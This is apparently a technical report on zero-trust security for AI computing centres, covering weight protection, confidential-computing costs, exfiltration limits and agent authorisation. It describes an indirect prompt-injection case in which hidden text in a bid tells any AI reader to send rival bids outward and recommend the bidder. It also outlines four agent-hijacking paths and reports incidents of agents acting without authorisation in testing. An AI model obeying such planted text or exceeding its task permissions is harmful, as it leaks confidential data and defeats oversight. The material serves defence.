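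The result is encouraging, but it does not show that a large training cluster could encrypt its fabric without losing speed. The card processes 512 bits at a time, 250 million times a second, so it can handle at most 128 gigabits per second. A 400-gigabit link would need four such circuits in parallel, or a faster chip. The example also uses AES in electronic codebook mode, which turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks and cannot detect tampering. A production system would need a stronger mode, with a separate check that each message is intact.

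Even a small loss of speed can waste many accelerator-hours in a long run. Suppose each training step takes 10 seconds, including 2 seconds in which the accelerators wait for the network. If encryption reduces the usable bandwidth by 5 per cent, the wait grows by about 0.1 seconds and the step by about 1 per cent. Over 60 days on 16,000 accelerators, that adds up to roughly 240,000 accelerator-hours. A centre should measure the loss on its own jobs before it decides, because some jobs spend much less time waiting for the network than others.

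Encryption also needs a system for distributing keys. If all the nodes in a job share one key, an intruder on any of them can read any traffic they intercept from the others. Using a separate key for each pair of nodes prevents this, but the cards then have to store and renew many more keys.

### Should a training fabric be one trusted zone?

Leaving a single tenant's fabric unencrypted is easiest to justify when one job occupies all of it. Every node runs the same program, belongs to the same project and is allowed to read the same data. An intruder who takes over one node gets the weights or corrections held there, whether or not the links are encrypted. The cables may run only between racks in a locked hall, and each of the 2,000 nodes has already passed attestation. Encryption here may use a good deal of computing time and stop few attacks.

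The zero-trust objection is that this again bases trust on location. Encryption would protect the job against a compromised switch, a device attached to a cable, or a technician who copies traffic during a repair. The zone may also gain a second tenant if the centre lends 200 idle nodes to another project or a mistake in the partition settings joins two fabrics. Guo and colleagues warn that full control of one node can mean full control of all of them, so a zone of 2,000 nodes is a large one to trust.

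The two sides are partly concerned with different attackers, since encryption does little against an intruder who already controls a node and partitions do little against one who controls a switch. For a single tenant's training run, it seems reasonable to treat the fabric as one zone for now, provided the zone lasts only as long as the job. The centre should admit only attested nodes, give the fabric no route to the outside, and have the storage servers check the job's identity. It should also record the lack of encryption as an exception and review that exception whenever it buys new network cards. When several tenants share a fabric, a single trusted zone is no longer justified, and each tenant needs at least its own partition.

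Some centres may prefer to rely on physically isolating the cluster, with no connection to any outside network. STIG Viewer reproduces text, apparently from an older revision of SP 800-53, that allows organisations to protect transmitted data either by physical means, such as protected cabling, or by encryption. The current control on encryption requires cryptographic mechanisms and does not mention a physical alternative. An agency that relies on locked rooms instead of encryption should therefore document this as a departure from the baseline.

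Isolation blocks an attacker who has only an internet connection more reliably than any access rule can. But it does not stop a malicious insider, and staff still have to bring in data, software and firmware updates. The SolarWinds intruders hid their code in a genuine update, and a similar update could reach an isolated cluster on a disk. Isolation would make it harder for the malicious code to receive instructions or send data out, but the code could still damage the model. A model that serves outside users cannot run on a completely isolated cluster. Isolation is therefore most useful as an addition to zero-trust controls for sensitive training, and an isolated centre still needs to divide its internal network.

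### Preparing for quantum computers

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the public-key methods that machines use to agree on encryption keys and sign certificates. Nobody is known to have one yet, but some industry experts think one could appear in the 2030s, according to Biometric Update's *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity*. An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once such a computer exists, so information that must stay secret for many years is already at risk.

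An audit GAO published in 2026 found that none of the 24 major agencies had completed the initial preparations. Only one had a full, prioritised inventory of its vulnerable encryption. Another 21 had partial inventories, one had barely started and one had nothing. No agency had a complete cost estimate, and none had tested quantum-resistant encryption in its own systems. Eighteen reported that they lacked the expertise to compile their inventories and had no plan to acquire it. The findings come from a restricted report of September 2025, and GAO did not check for later corrections, so some agencies may have made progress since.

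OMB's June 2026 memorandum M-26-15 gave civilian agencies until 22 October to submit migration plans. By the end of 2030, agencies must change how priority systems agree on keys, and in 2031 they must move those systems to new digital signatures. The target for the remaining systems is 2035. Priority systems include high-value assets and high-impact systems, and some federal AI clusters could qualify as either. National security systems follow separate rules.

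For an AI cluster, the order of these deadlines makes sense. An attacker who records a transfer of model weights today may be able to read it in ten years, although the weights may have lost much of their value. Forging the signature on a job certificate that expired after an hour would be useless by then. Firmware signatures are a greater concern because they must stay trustworthy for as long as the hardware is in service. Accelerators such as the H100 leave the factory with a fixed secret key, and a centre may have to replace the chip to change the signature method that depends on it. Agencies buying accelerators for use beyond 2031 should ask manufacturers about this now.

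Quantum-resistant public-key methods should add little overhead to encrypting the fabric. Machines use public-key methods mainly when they open a connection or renew its keys, and the connections in a training run can stay open for weeks. The data itself is encrypted with a faster symmetric cipher, usually AES, which is much less vulnerable to quantum computers. Agencies will likely have the most difficulty finding every device and program that uses the old methods.

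## Protecting training data and model weights

Network encryption protects data only while it moves. Training data and model weights also sit on storage servers for months, and a job has to decrypt them before an accelerator can use them. Federal zero-trust policy deals mostly with stored documents, so agencies must decide for themselves how to categorise a trained model and protect it while it runs.

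### The federal data requirements

OMB set modest data goals in M-22-09. GovWin's *OMB Puts Federal Agencies on the Path to Zero Trust Cybersecurity* explains that agencies must begin to automate data categorisation, focusing on tagging sensitive documents and managing access to them. They must also audit access to their encrypted data in commercial clouds.

OMB left the detail to a joint working group of data and security officers, who wrote the CISO Council's *Federal Zero Trust Data Security Guide* (2024). The guide is non-binding, and a federal catalogue page, *Browse "zero trust" resources by category*, lists a newer edition from May 2025. Under the 2024 text, an agency preparing to train a model on its benefit claims would take these steps:

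1. It lists the claims in its data inventory. The Evidence Act of 2018 already requires a comprehensive inventory, as far as is practicable. The guide suggests starting with high-value assets and high-impact systems.
2. It categorises the claims by the harm that their loss or misuse would cause. FIPS 199, a federal standard, supplies the low, moderate and high ratings, and NIST suggests ratings for common types of information.
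3. It labels them. The guide recommends starting with the categories of controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not classified but which law or policy still protects. Labels should apply to whole documents instead of individual fields, and agencies should test automatic labelling for accuracy.
4. It restricts access to the people and programs that need the claims for their work.
5. It monitors and audits that access.

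The guide also advises agencies to collect and disclose no more personal data than the purpose requires. For example, the agency could remove names and account numbers before training, although someone may still identify a claimant by combining several datasets.

These steps also apply to model weights. The guide repeats CISA's definition of data, which covers files and fragments on federal systems and in backups, so a checkpoint clearly qualifies.

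### What category a trained model should have

Labels attached to documents do not carry over to a model trained on them. The software that prepares the text breaks it into short fragments called tokens, joins them into long sequences and saves the result in large files without the original documents' labels. During training, each record slightly changes billions of weights, and nobody can identify which changes came from a restricted file. The finished model may still be able to repeat parts of that file word for word.

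The guide's advice on categories and labels does not cover this case. It does warn that combining datasets can violate people's privacy, and a model trained on millions of records is an extreme example of such aggregation. FIPS 200 partly helps by requiring agencies to protect a system according to the most sensitive information it holds. This requirement determines the controls on the training cluster, but it does not provide a label that stays with the model when somebody copies it to another system.

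Executive Order 13526, of 2009, requires anyone who restates classified information or generates it in a new form to carry over the original markings. This rule would seem to cover a model that can reproduce a secret report. However, the order does not mention model weights, and it does not apply to unclassified records such as benefit claims.

A cautious agency would give the model the highest category of anything in its training data and lower that category only after a review. Under this rule, one restricted document in a thousand would make the whole model restricted, and most of the staff it was meant to help might lose access. Testing cannot fully solve the problem, because a model that leaks no records during tests may still leak one later.

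Keeping the restricted records out of the main model is often better. The agency can train that model on unrestricted data, then train a small, separate set of weights on the restricted records and let only cleared staff load those weights. Or it can leave the records in a database that the model searches when it answers, so that the database can check each user's permissions. In every case, the team needs a list of the datasets that went into each checkpoint and each dataset's category, because nobody can reliably reconstruct that list from the weights.

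### Encryption at rest

The SP 800-53 baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems include encryption of stored data. Storage systems commonly use two keys. A data key encrypts a model checkpoint, and a key service holds a second key that encrypts the data key. When a job needs the checkpoint, the key service decrypts the data key on request from the job. The centre can withdraw access by changing the permissions on the second key, without re-encrypting terabytes of data.

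Encryption at rest protects against a thief who steals a drive or a storage administrator who copies files directly from the disks. It does little against an intruder on a compute node, because the job running there has already obtained the key and the weights are unencrypted in memory, where anyone with full control of the node can read them.

### Releasing keys only to attested machines

A centre can configure its key service to refuse any machine that has not proved what software it is running. The exchange relies on attestation, the signed evidence described earlier for admitting servers:

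1. The job starts inside a confidential virtual machine, an area of the server that the host's own operating system cannot read. It creates a new pair of cryptographic keys there.
2. The key service asks the processor and the accelerators for attestation reports. The processor's report also includes a fingerprint of the new public key.
3. The key service checks the reports against its policy, which might name one approved version of the job's software and require every accelerator to be in confidential mode.
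4. If everything matches, the service encrypts the data key with the job's public key. Only the confidential virtual machine holds the private key that can unlock it.
5. The job decrypts the weights in protected memory and sends them to the accelerators over an encrypted link.

An administrator can still copy the encrypted file or restart the server, but neither reveals the weights. The scheme depends on the approved software, however. If that software includes a debugging command that writes the weights to an ordinary disk, the machine will pass every check and still leak them. If the cluster's administrators run the key service, they can approve a version that leaks the weights, so a separate team should run it and policy changes should need approval from two people.

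Withdrawing permission stops future key releases but does not erase weights that a job has already loaded. The key service can also become a point of failure. A running job would continue through an outage, but a job that crashed could not read its last checkpoint until the service returned.

M-22-09 does not require attested key release, but adding it is one of the more useful steps an agency can take to protect weights that a foreign intelligence service might want. With attested key release, the data can be read only if the hardware passes a check.

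### Where confidential computing protects data

In confidential computing, accelerators decrypt data and calculate on it normally, while the hardware prevents other software from accessing it. The CISO Council describes confidential computing as processing information while it is still encrypted, which is not quite accurate for accelerators.

Published accounts disagree about whether memory inside the accelerator is encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* says it is. Yin and Wang (2026), citing work by Gu and colleagues in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that access controls protect this memory without encrypting it. Their explanation fits their measurements better, because calculations inside the accelerator ran at 99.8 per cent of normal speed.

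| Where the data is | Protection on recent NVIDIA hardware |
|---|---|
| Server's main memory | The processor encrypts it with keys the host does not have |
| Between processor and accelerator | Both ends encrypt it and pass it through a shared staging area |
| Accelerator memory | Hardware access controls block the host |
| Between accelerators in one server | The accelerators encrypt it on Blackwell, NVIDIA's newer generation |
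| Between servers | Network cards lose direct access to accelerator memory, so data must go through the processors |
| Storage | The job must encrypt checkpoints before it writes them |

The administrator still controls the physical machine and can switch it off. They can also see when a job runs, how many accelerators it uses and roughly how much data it moves. Gu and colleagues found exposed command information and control registers on the H100, which may reveal more.

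On B300 servers, the host also runs the software that configures the links between accelerators. Yin and Wang point out that a tenant can check whether those links are healthy but cannot verify which program configured them or where its traffic may go. They consider this an attestation gap that single-accelerator systems do not have.

Confidential mode also makes it harder for engineers to diagnose performance problems, such as a slow node. It disables detailed profiling and precise timers on the accelerator because these could reveal protected data.

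### The cost on one accelerator

Most of the slowdown in confidential mode comes from moving data into and out of the accelerator. Yin and Wang measured transfers from the processor to a B300 at 55 gigabytes per second with confidential mode off and 11 with it on. Programs that make many small transfers slow down the most, because each transfer adds a fixed delay. The figures below compare confidential mode with the same hardware running unprotected.

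*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that Qwen3-8B, a small language model, lost 34 to 39 per cent of its throughput in confidential mode when run on one B200 accelerator with standard serving software. That software normally copies each new token back to the processor while the accelerator starts on the next one, but in confidential mode the accelerator has to wait for the copy to finish.

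The researchers moved the copying to a separate thread and tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B. Its losses stayed below 1 per cent as simultaneous requests rose from 1 to 32, although the loss reached 6.5 per cent with one combination of long inputs and long outputs. The two tests used different models, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that most of the loss comes from software that agencies can replace.

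Yin and Wang reached a similar conclusion on one B300. Qwen3.6-27B lost 13 per cent of its throughput in one test and 26 per cent in another, which excluded start-up time. Changing one scheduling option recovered 57 per cent of the loss in a further test. GPT-OSS-120B lost only about 1 per cent when requests arrived slowly enough to leave the accelerator partly idle. Loading that model in confidential mode took 287 seconds with the default method and 8.4 seconds with one designed for the slower link, which matters when a failed server must be restored quickly.

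Both papers come from companies that work on confidential computing and so have an interest in the results. Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once before their access to the machine ended, so their results are good evidence of large effects but not of differences of a few percentage points.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites two earlier studies of the H100 that also point to data transfer. One identified transfers between processor and accelerator as an important source of overhead, and the other found that switching between models was slower in confidential mode. In *Securing AI Inference in the Cloud* (2024), Mohan and colleagues asked whether the combination of protected processors and accelerators was ready for use. The newer measurements suggest that speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid this combination when using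 a single accelerator with up-to-date software.

However, faster accelerators can make the problem look worse. Yin and Wang found that the same workload lost about 10 per cent on the slower RTX Pro 6000 and about 26 per cent on the B300. The B300 does the calculations much faster, but its link to the processor is not much faster.

### The cost of inference on several accelerators

A large model may need several accelerators, which exchange partial results for every token. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured a performance loss of about 3 per cent on eight B200s for MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. The loss was 1.5 per cent on four B200s.

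The loss was larger for short answers, rising to 14 per cent on eight accelerators when answers were 256 tokens long. The model processes the whole prompt at once, which sends a burst of encrypted traffic between accelerators, and this overhead is a larger share of the total work when the answer is short. An agency that uses a model to sort documents into categories may therefore see a larger loss than one that uses it to draft reports.

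Operators can reduce the loss by splitting a model across no more accelerators than it needs. In this test, four accelerators delivered 94 per cent of the throughput of eight, with half the encryption penalty.

### The cost of training

Accelerators exchange far more data during training. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the overhead of all-reduce, the step in which accelerators pool their corrections. The accelerators usually form a ring and pass pieces of the corrections around it.

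With *n* accelerators, each one performs 4(*n* − 1) encryption or decryption operations per exchange, or 4*k*(*n* − 1) in a training step with *k* exchanges. Training GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model, required 142 exchanges per step, so each of four accelerators performed 1,704 operations. Training ResNet-50, an image model, required five exchanges per step, or 60 operations per accelerator.

Lee and colleagues found that protected training on four accelerators took 8.68 times as long as unprotected training on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Combining many small exchanges into a few large ones reduced the GPT-2-XL figure to 3.03 times.

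These figures probably overstate the overhead on current hardware. NVIDIA had not released the drivers that the researchers needed, so they simulated the encryption in software. They checked the simulation against a real H100 and found it accurate for language models, but they could not test the links between accelerators with only one. They also trained GPT-2-XL on one example at a time per accelerator, which left very little calculation to offset the overhead of each exchange.

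Real Blackwell hardware did much better. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that, on one server with eight B200s, turning on confidential computing made each training step 13 per cent longer for a model with 41 billion parameters and 11 per cent longer for one with about 43 billion. The slowdown for the first model was 24 per cent when it used FP8, a less precise number format. FP8 speeds up calculation, so the encrypted exchanges make up a larger share of the work.

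None of these tests covers a cluster of many servers, where confidential mode has a more serious drawback because it stops network cards from using RDMA to reach accelerator memory. Data must instead go from the accelerator to the processor, across the compute fabric, and through another processor to the receiving accelerator.

A rough calculation suggests that this could make training take much longer. The encrypted path between a B200 and its processor carries about 10 gigabytes per second, while a 400-gigabit network link carries 50. If a 10-second training step includes 2 seconds of waiting for the network, a fivefold increase in that wait would lengthen the step to 18 seconds and a 60-day run to 108 days. Yin and Wang reached 34 gigabytes per second on a B300 by running several processes at once. At that speed the step would take about 11 seconds, but only if every accelerator in the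 server could sustain it at the same time.

A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, would let accelerators and network cards join the protected area directly and could restore RDMA. The B200 system in these tests did not yet support it. For now, confidential computing is practical for inference and for training within one server. Large training runs still rely mainly on attested machines, a closed fabric and a guarded building for protection.

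### Physical attacks on protected memory

Confidential computing should keep out a dishonest administrator, but an administrator who works in the building may be able to open a server. In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that use a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The equipment cost about $50 to $1,000. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on an older type of memory, and TEE.fail worked on DDR5, which current servers use.

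The attacks exploit a trade-off in memory encryption. To save time and space, the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same value, so someone watching the connection to memory can spot repetitions. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports.

This is a serious problem for attested key release. A thief with a stolen attestation key can make an unprotected machine look protected, and the key service will then send that machine the decryption key for the weights. TEE.fail showed that forged reports could also undermine the checks on work running on NVIDIA accelerators, although the attack did not read the accelerators' own memory.

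Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim their products resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. NVIDIA said that physical controls reduce the risk. An agency that runs its own guarded data hall can reasonably accept that answer. It is less reassuring for an agency that rents machines in a commercial cloud, where confidential computing should exclude the provider's staff too.

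Centres can limit the damage by releasing keys only to processors on their own inventory. A signing key from a server bought elsewhere would then be useless. This does not help if the attacker opens one of the listed servers, so locked racks, cameras and tamper seals remain necessary.

### Limits on outbound bandwidth

A centre can also make the weights slower to steal by limiting the speed of outbound connections. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, the copy would take about 18.5 days, which gives the centre a much better chance of noticing.

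Compression shortens these times. Storing each parameter in one byte halves the copy to 1 terabyte, which takes about 9.3 days to transfer over the slower connection. At half a byte per parameter, the transfer takes about 4.6 days. The model loses some accuracy, but the stolen copy may still be very useful. A centre should therefore base its limit on the smallest version worth stealing, not on the original file.

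An attacker can defeat a limit that applies to each connection or account by splitting the copy across several of them. Twenty connections at 10 megabits per second each would carry the full 2 terabytes in about 22 hours. The limit has to cover all traffic leaving the cluster, including backups and administrators' connections. Copying more slowly would not get around a total limit, but it may hide the theft. At one-tenth of the permitted rate, the uncompressed copy would take 185 days and might look like ordinary traffic.

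Inference needs little outbound capacity. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so 10 megabits per second can carry roughly 300,000 tokens a second. The server with eight B200s produced about 6,000 a second at its busiest in the MiniMax tests. The addresses and formatting around each token can take up many times more space than the text, so the centre would have to measure its real traffic before choosing a limit.

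Research clusters are harder to restrict because scientists send large results to other institutions. A centre could put the weights in a separate zone with a low limit on outbound data and leave the data transfer nodes outside it. Exports of weights could use a separate route that opens only after two people approve.

Administrators can change an outbound bandwidth limit set in software, so the strongest limit is a physical connection that cannot run any faster. Even that does not stop someone from carrying out a drive, since a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. The SP 800-53 catalogue includes a control on preventing data from leaving a system without permission, but none of its standard baselines requires it, and M-22-09 sets no limit on outbound bandwidth.

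### RAND's five security levels

Zero-trust rules do not say how strong an attacker a centre should be able to resist. RAND, a US research institute, addressed that question in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report, by Nevo and colleagues, proposes five security levels, each named for the kind of attack that a centre at that level could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
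|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | A hundred people, one year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

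RAND's security levels are proposals by outside researchers and are not binding. Many of the basic measures in the lower levels, such as strong logins and encrypted storage, overlap with M-22-09 and the SP 800-53 controls. There is less overlap for the measures aimed specifically at model weights.

| RAND's measure | Position under federal rules |
|---|---|
| Let fewer people reach the weights | Largely required for moderate and high systems, through least privilege |
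| Have outside experts attack the system | Partly required, since M-22-09 calls for independent testing of applications |
| Harden the interfaces through which people use a model | Partly required, since agencies must treat applications as if they faced the internet |
| Run an insider-threat programme | Required by a separate 2011 executive order for agencies with access to classified networks |
| Keep every copy of the weights on a few monitored systems | Not required by M-22-09 |
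| Use confidential computing | Not required, though the CISO Council suggests it |
| Physically limit outbound bandwidth | Not required by M-22-09 |
| Build hardware that holds the weights and only answers queries | Not required by M-22-09 |
| Train models on completely isolated networks | Not required, since M-22-09 asks agencies to separate systems but not to disconnect them |

RAND reserves the last three measures for the fifth level. It concluded in 2024 that no AI developer could yet reach that level, and that doing so would take years and probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a later project devoted to the fifth level, has published its own draft proposals on machines, networks, staff, buildings and suppliers.

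An agency does not need the fifth level for every model. A system that sorts benefit claims mainly needs protection for the claims, which the existing federal rules address fairly well. An agency that holds the weights of a leading model should expect an attacker who can recruit staff, tamper with deliveries and wait for years. M-22-09 would give it a sound base, but the agency would have to add most of the stronger measures voluntarily or write them into its contracts.

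## Controlling access to models and the actions of AI agents

Protecting a model's weights keeps a thief from running a private copy, but an agency also has to control the copy it runs itself. Someone with a valid account might use the model to read records meant for other people, and an AI agent connected to the model may be able to send email, change files or run code. M-22-09 sets binding requirements for the applications through which people use a model, but it does not mention AI agents.

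### What OMB requires of applications

Each agency must run a dedicated programme for testing the security of its applications and hire specialist firms to evaluate them independently. Before an agency authorises a system, both automated tools and human experts must analyse it, and OMB can ask for the latest assessment at any time. In OMB's example of a web form, a scanner can find common configuration mistakes, but a tester also has to submit deliberately invalid data and see how the application responds. On an inference service, the tester might try to read another user's conversation, call a model that the test account is not authorised to use, or plant instructions in a document that the service will retrieve.

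Agencies must also accept vulnerability reports from the public for any internet-accessible system, and the reports must go directly to the system's owner. An agency should decide in advance whether a prompt that makes a model reveal restricted text counts as a vulnerability, so that outside researchers who find one know whether to report it.

OMB is less strict about how agencies deploy software, saying that they "should work toward" immutable workloads, which staff cannot modify once they are in service. To patch a model server, staff build a new version and replace the old one. All the servers then run the same software, and hardly anyone needs login access.

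Replacing software in this way does not prove where the new software came from. A centre that wants to run only verified builds can have its build system sign each finished container, a package that holds a program and the libraries it needs. The servers then start only containers with a valid signature.

Model files need a similar check. Some formats can hold code that runs as soon as a server loads the file, so a model downloaded from a public website could compromise the server. The centre can convert each new model on an isolated machine to a format that stores only numbers, then sign the result. The signature shows that the file is the one the centre approved, but not whether the people who trained the model taught it to misbehave when it reads a particular phrase.

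### The inference gateway

The inference gateway is a natural policy enforcement point, but it must pass each caller's identity on to the model servers. It can do so as follows:

1. The user signs in through the agency's identity system, and the application she is using presents its own workload certificate.
2. The gateway asks the policy decision point whether this person may use this model, through this application and from this device.
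3. If the answer is yes, the gateway attaches a signed token that names the user, her organisation, the application and the model. The token expires after a minute or so.
4. The model server rejects any request without a valid token, even if it comes from another machine in the cluster.
5. When the model needs documents, the search service receives the user's identity too and makes its own check.

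OMB separates coarse-grained authorisation, which determines who may open an application, from fine-grained authorisation, which determines what data they can reach inside it. The gateway handles coarse-grained authorisation, and the search service handles fine-grained authorisation. OMB also wants agencies to rely less on fixed roles and more on attributes of the user, the data and the device. A role might let every claims analyst use a benefits model, while an attribute rule could also require the analyst's laptop to have current patches and the case to be assigned to her.

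### Tenants who share accelerators and caches

A model server usually processes requests from several users together. It may also cache intermediate results so that it does not have to process the same opening text twice. Both techniques save a great deal of computing time, but they can put different tenants' data in the memory of one accelerator.

A shared cache can reveal information even if no tenant can read its contents. Suppose a server processes 10,000 input tokens a second. The first 2,000 tokens of a prompt take 0.2 seconds to process if they are new and almost no time if they are cached. A user at another agency could submit a guess and learn from the delay whether somebody had recently sent the same text. Guessing a whole document this way is impractical, but confirming one unknown entry on a standard form might be feasible.

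To prevent this, the server can include the tenant's identifier in the label it uses to look up cached text, so that each tenant finds only its own entries. The service's standing instructions can stay in a shared cache because they are the same for everyone and contain no tenant data.

Keeping tenants apart on the accelerator is more expensive. If only the serving program separates their requests, one bug could send an answer to the wrong user. Some accelerators can divide their memory in hardware, and a centre can also give each tenant its own accelerators, but either approach leaves capacity idle when a tenant sends few requests. It seems reasonable to let offices share accelerators only if they handle the same category of data.

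### Filtering documents before the model reads them

Many services use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches an agency's documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. The search service often runs under one account that can read every document. If it adds a personnel file to the input, an instruction not to reveal the file offers little protection, because a user may be able to write a prompt that gets the model to reveal it anyway.

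The service should therefore apply the user's permissions before any text reaches the model. It stores each passage with the access list of the document it came from, and searches only the passages that the user may read. If it picked the ten best matches first and then removed eight that the user may not read, the model would have only two passages to work with, and the user might infer from the short answer that restricted documents exist.

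Permissions also change, so if the service copies the access lists once a night, someone who loses access in the morning can keep getting answers from the documents all day. Checking the original document's permissions at the moment of retrieval prevents this but adds a small delay. Stored answers need the same check, since an answer written for a manager may contain text from documents that her staff cannot open.

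Even a perfect filter does not solve the problem of aggregation, which affects retrieved passages as well as training data. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an agency should rate the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result. The paper is a NIST draft for comment and does not answer these questions. It also excludes retrieval-augmented generation from NIST's project on agents.

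### Giving an agent its own identity

An agent works in a loop. Its software sends the user's request to a model, and the model proposes an action, such as opening a file. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step. The model produces only text, which has no effect until the software acts on it, so an enforcement point can check each action first.

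Giving an agent the user's own password or account is the quickest way to set it up, but NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns against this because nobody can then tell from the records whether the person or the agent acted. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. It also warns against long-lived API keys, which let anyone who holds one call a service and often grant broad access. A short-lived token tied to a private key is safer, as with a job's certificate.

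The agent then needs delegated authority, a permission that amounts to "this agent, for this user, for this task, until this time". If *U* is the set of things the user may do, *A* the set that the agency has approved for this agent, and *T* the set that the task requires, the agent should receive only what appears in all three:

*P* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

For example, suppose a user can open 40 folders, the agency has approved the agent for 12 of them, and the task requires one. The agent can open only that one. If it passes part of the work to a second agent, the second agent should receive the same permissions or fewer. NIST names a draft specification, Transaction Tokens, that is meant to carry such limits from one agent to the next.

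Defining *T* is the hard part. An agent that summarises a folder needs predictable permissions, but one that investigates why a training run slowed down may need access to logs, code and machines that nobody could list beforehand. Booth and colleagues ask how least privilege can work in such cases. The agent's model should not set its own limits, because text it reads during the task could influence the choice.

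An agent can instead ask a person to approve each additional permission, but NIST warns that frequent requests train people to click "allow" without reading. Two-person approval has the same weakness. As an alternative, NIST mentions a "flight plan", a set of actions that the user approves before the agent starts. This suits routine jobs better than open-ended investigations.

An agency must also be able to revoke a permission before it expires. It may need to stop one task, disable an agent everywhere or close the user's account, and the last two should cancel every permission that depends on them. But a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will accept a revoked token until it expires. If the token has ten minutes left, an agent that makes five requests a second could make another 3,000. Services that hold sensitive data should therefore consult the policy decision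 point at every request. The added delay matters little, because a model often takes seconds to choose its next step.

### NIST's work so far

None of NIST's work on agent identity binds agencies yet. Booth and colleagues published their draft in February 2026 and proposed to build on existing standards, including SPIFFE and OAuth 2.0, a common method for letting one program act on a user's behalf. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the draft drew more than 600 responses. In October NIST published ten design principles based on those responses. The principles include making each agent traceable to whoever launched it, keeping its access minimal and temporary, and recording its actions where it cannot alter them.

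NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order tells federal agencies to use for AI.) NIST plans a practice guide with worked examples, which would also be advisory. Until then, agencies have to work from general duties such as the least-privilege control in SP 800-53.

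### A document with hidden instructions

Suppose a contracting officer asks an agent to summarise a folder of bids for a bridge repair and save the summary in her team's shared folder, which forty people can open, including some who work for an outside contractor. One of the bids contains instructions, in white text on a white page, for any AI system that reads it to collect the other bids, send them to an outside address and recommend this bidder.

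This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will process. The model receives the officer's request and the bidder's text as one stream of words, and cannot reliably tell which of them it should obey. If the agent is using the officer's own account, it can do anything that she can. With permissions limited to the task, most of the harmful requests fail:

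| What the agent tries to do | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open last year's bids | Refused | The permission covers one folder |
| Email the bids to an outside address | Refused | The task does not include email |
| Upload them to a website | Refused | The agent may connect only to the document store and the model |
| Delete a rival's bid | Refused | The agent may read the bids but not change them |
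| Pass the job to an agent with wider access | Refused | The second agent cannot receive more than the first one has |
| Put a rival's confidential price in the summary | Allowed | The agent may read the bids and write the summary |
| Recommend the attacker's bid | Allowed | No access rule covers what the summary recommends |

The confidential price reaches the contractor's staff through two permissions that the agent needed for its work. The officer could prevent this by having the agent save the summary where only she can read it until she has checked it. The document store could also assign the summary the highest category of anything the agent read, and block it from being saved where outsiders have access. Neither measure corrects a biased recommendation, which the officer may notice only if she reads the bids herself.

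Many companies and research groups that advised NIST in early 2026 also doubted that the model could protect itself. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), they broadly agreed that indirect prompt injection was the leading threat. Several wanted at least one fixed enforcement layer outside the model, and one filing cited attacks that got past existing defences more than 90 per cent of the time. Some respondents, such as CrowdStrike, sell security products and could profit from such a requirement, but their argument is still sound, because a rule that the document store enforces works the same way whatever the model has read.

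Before each test, a centre should also check that the agent's machine is isolated by trying to connect to the outside from it, instead of relying on a diagram or a contractor's assurance. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a commentary by a security company's co-founder, counts about 30 accounts, disclosed by four AI laboratories between July and October 2026, of agents acting without authorisation during training or testing. It reports that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. In Anthropic's case, the test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

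### Monitoring agents on a supercomputer

Limiting an agent to one task is harder on a research cluster, where the file system usually checks only the user's Linux permissions. An agent that a researcher starts under her own account can open the files of every project she belongs to. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, November 2026) proposes "behavioural attestation", which means monitoring what such an agent does and stopping it when it goes beyond its task. Unlike the hardware attestation used to admit servers, this relies on evidence from software on the node about the agent's actions.

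Li and colleagues consider an authorised agent that an attacker has hijacked. The attacker can plant text in shared files or compromise a tool, but has no administrator rights and does not control the scheduler, the monitoring system or the company that supplies the model. In the first of four attacks, the agent reads instructions hidden in a shared data file. In the second, another user's job on the same node leaves instructions in a temporary folder. In the third, a compromised tool returns instructions with its results. In the fourth, one hijacked agent leaves data in a shared location for another to collect and send out. The centre has to allow the agent's encrypted connection to an outside model, and the data can leave through it.

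The AEGIS system starts with a profile that specifies which files, network addresses and tools an agent may use, how long it may run, and how it may share data. A user can write the profile, choose a template, or have a language model infer one from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's Slurm job, so an attacker cannot substitute a more permissive one.

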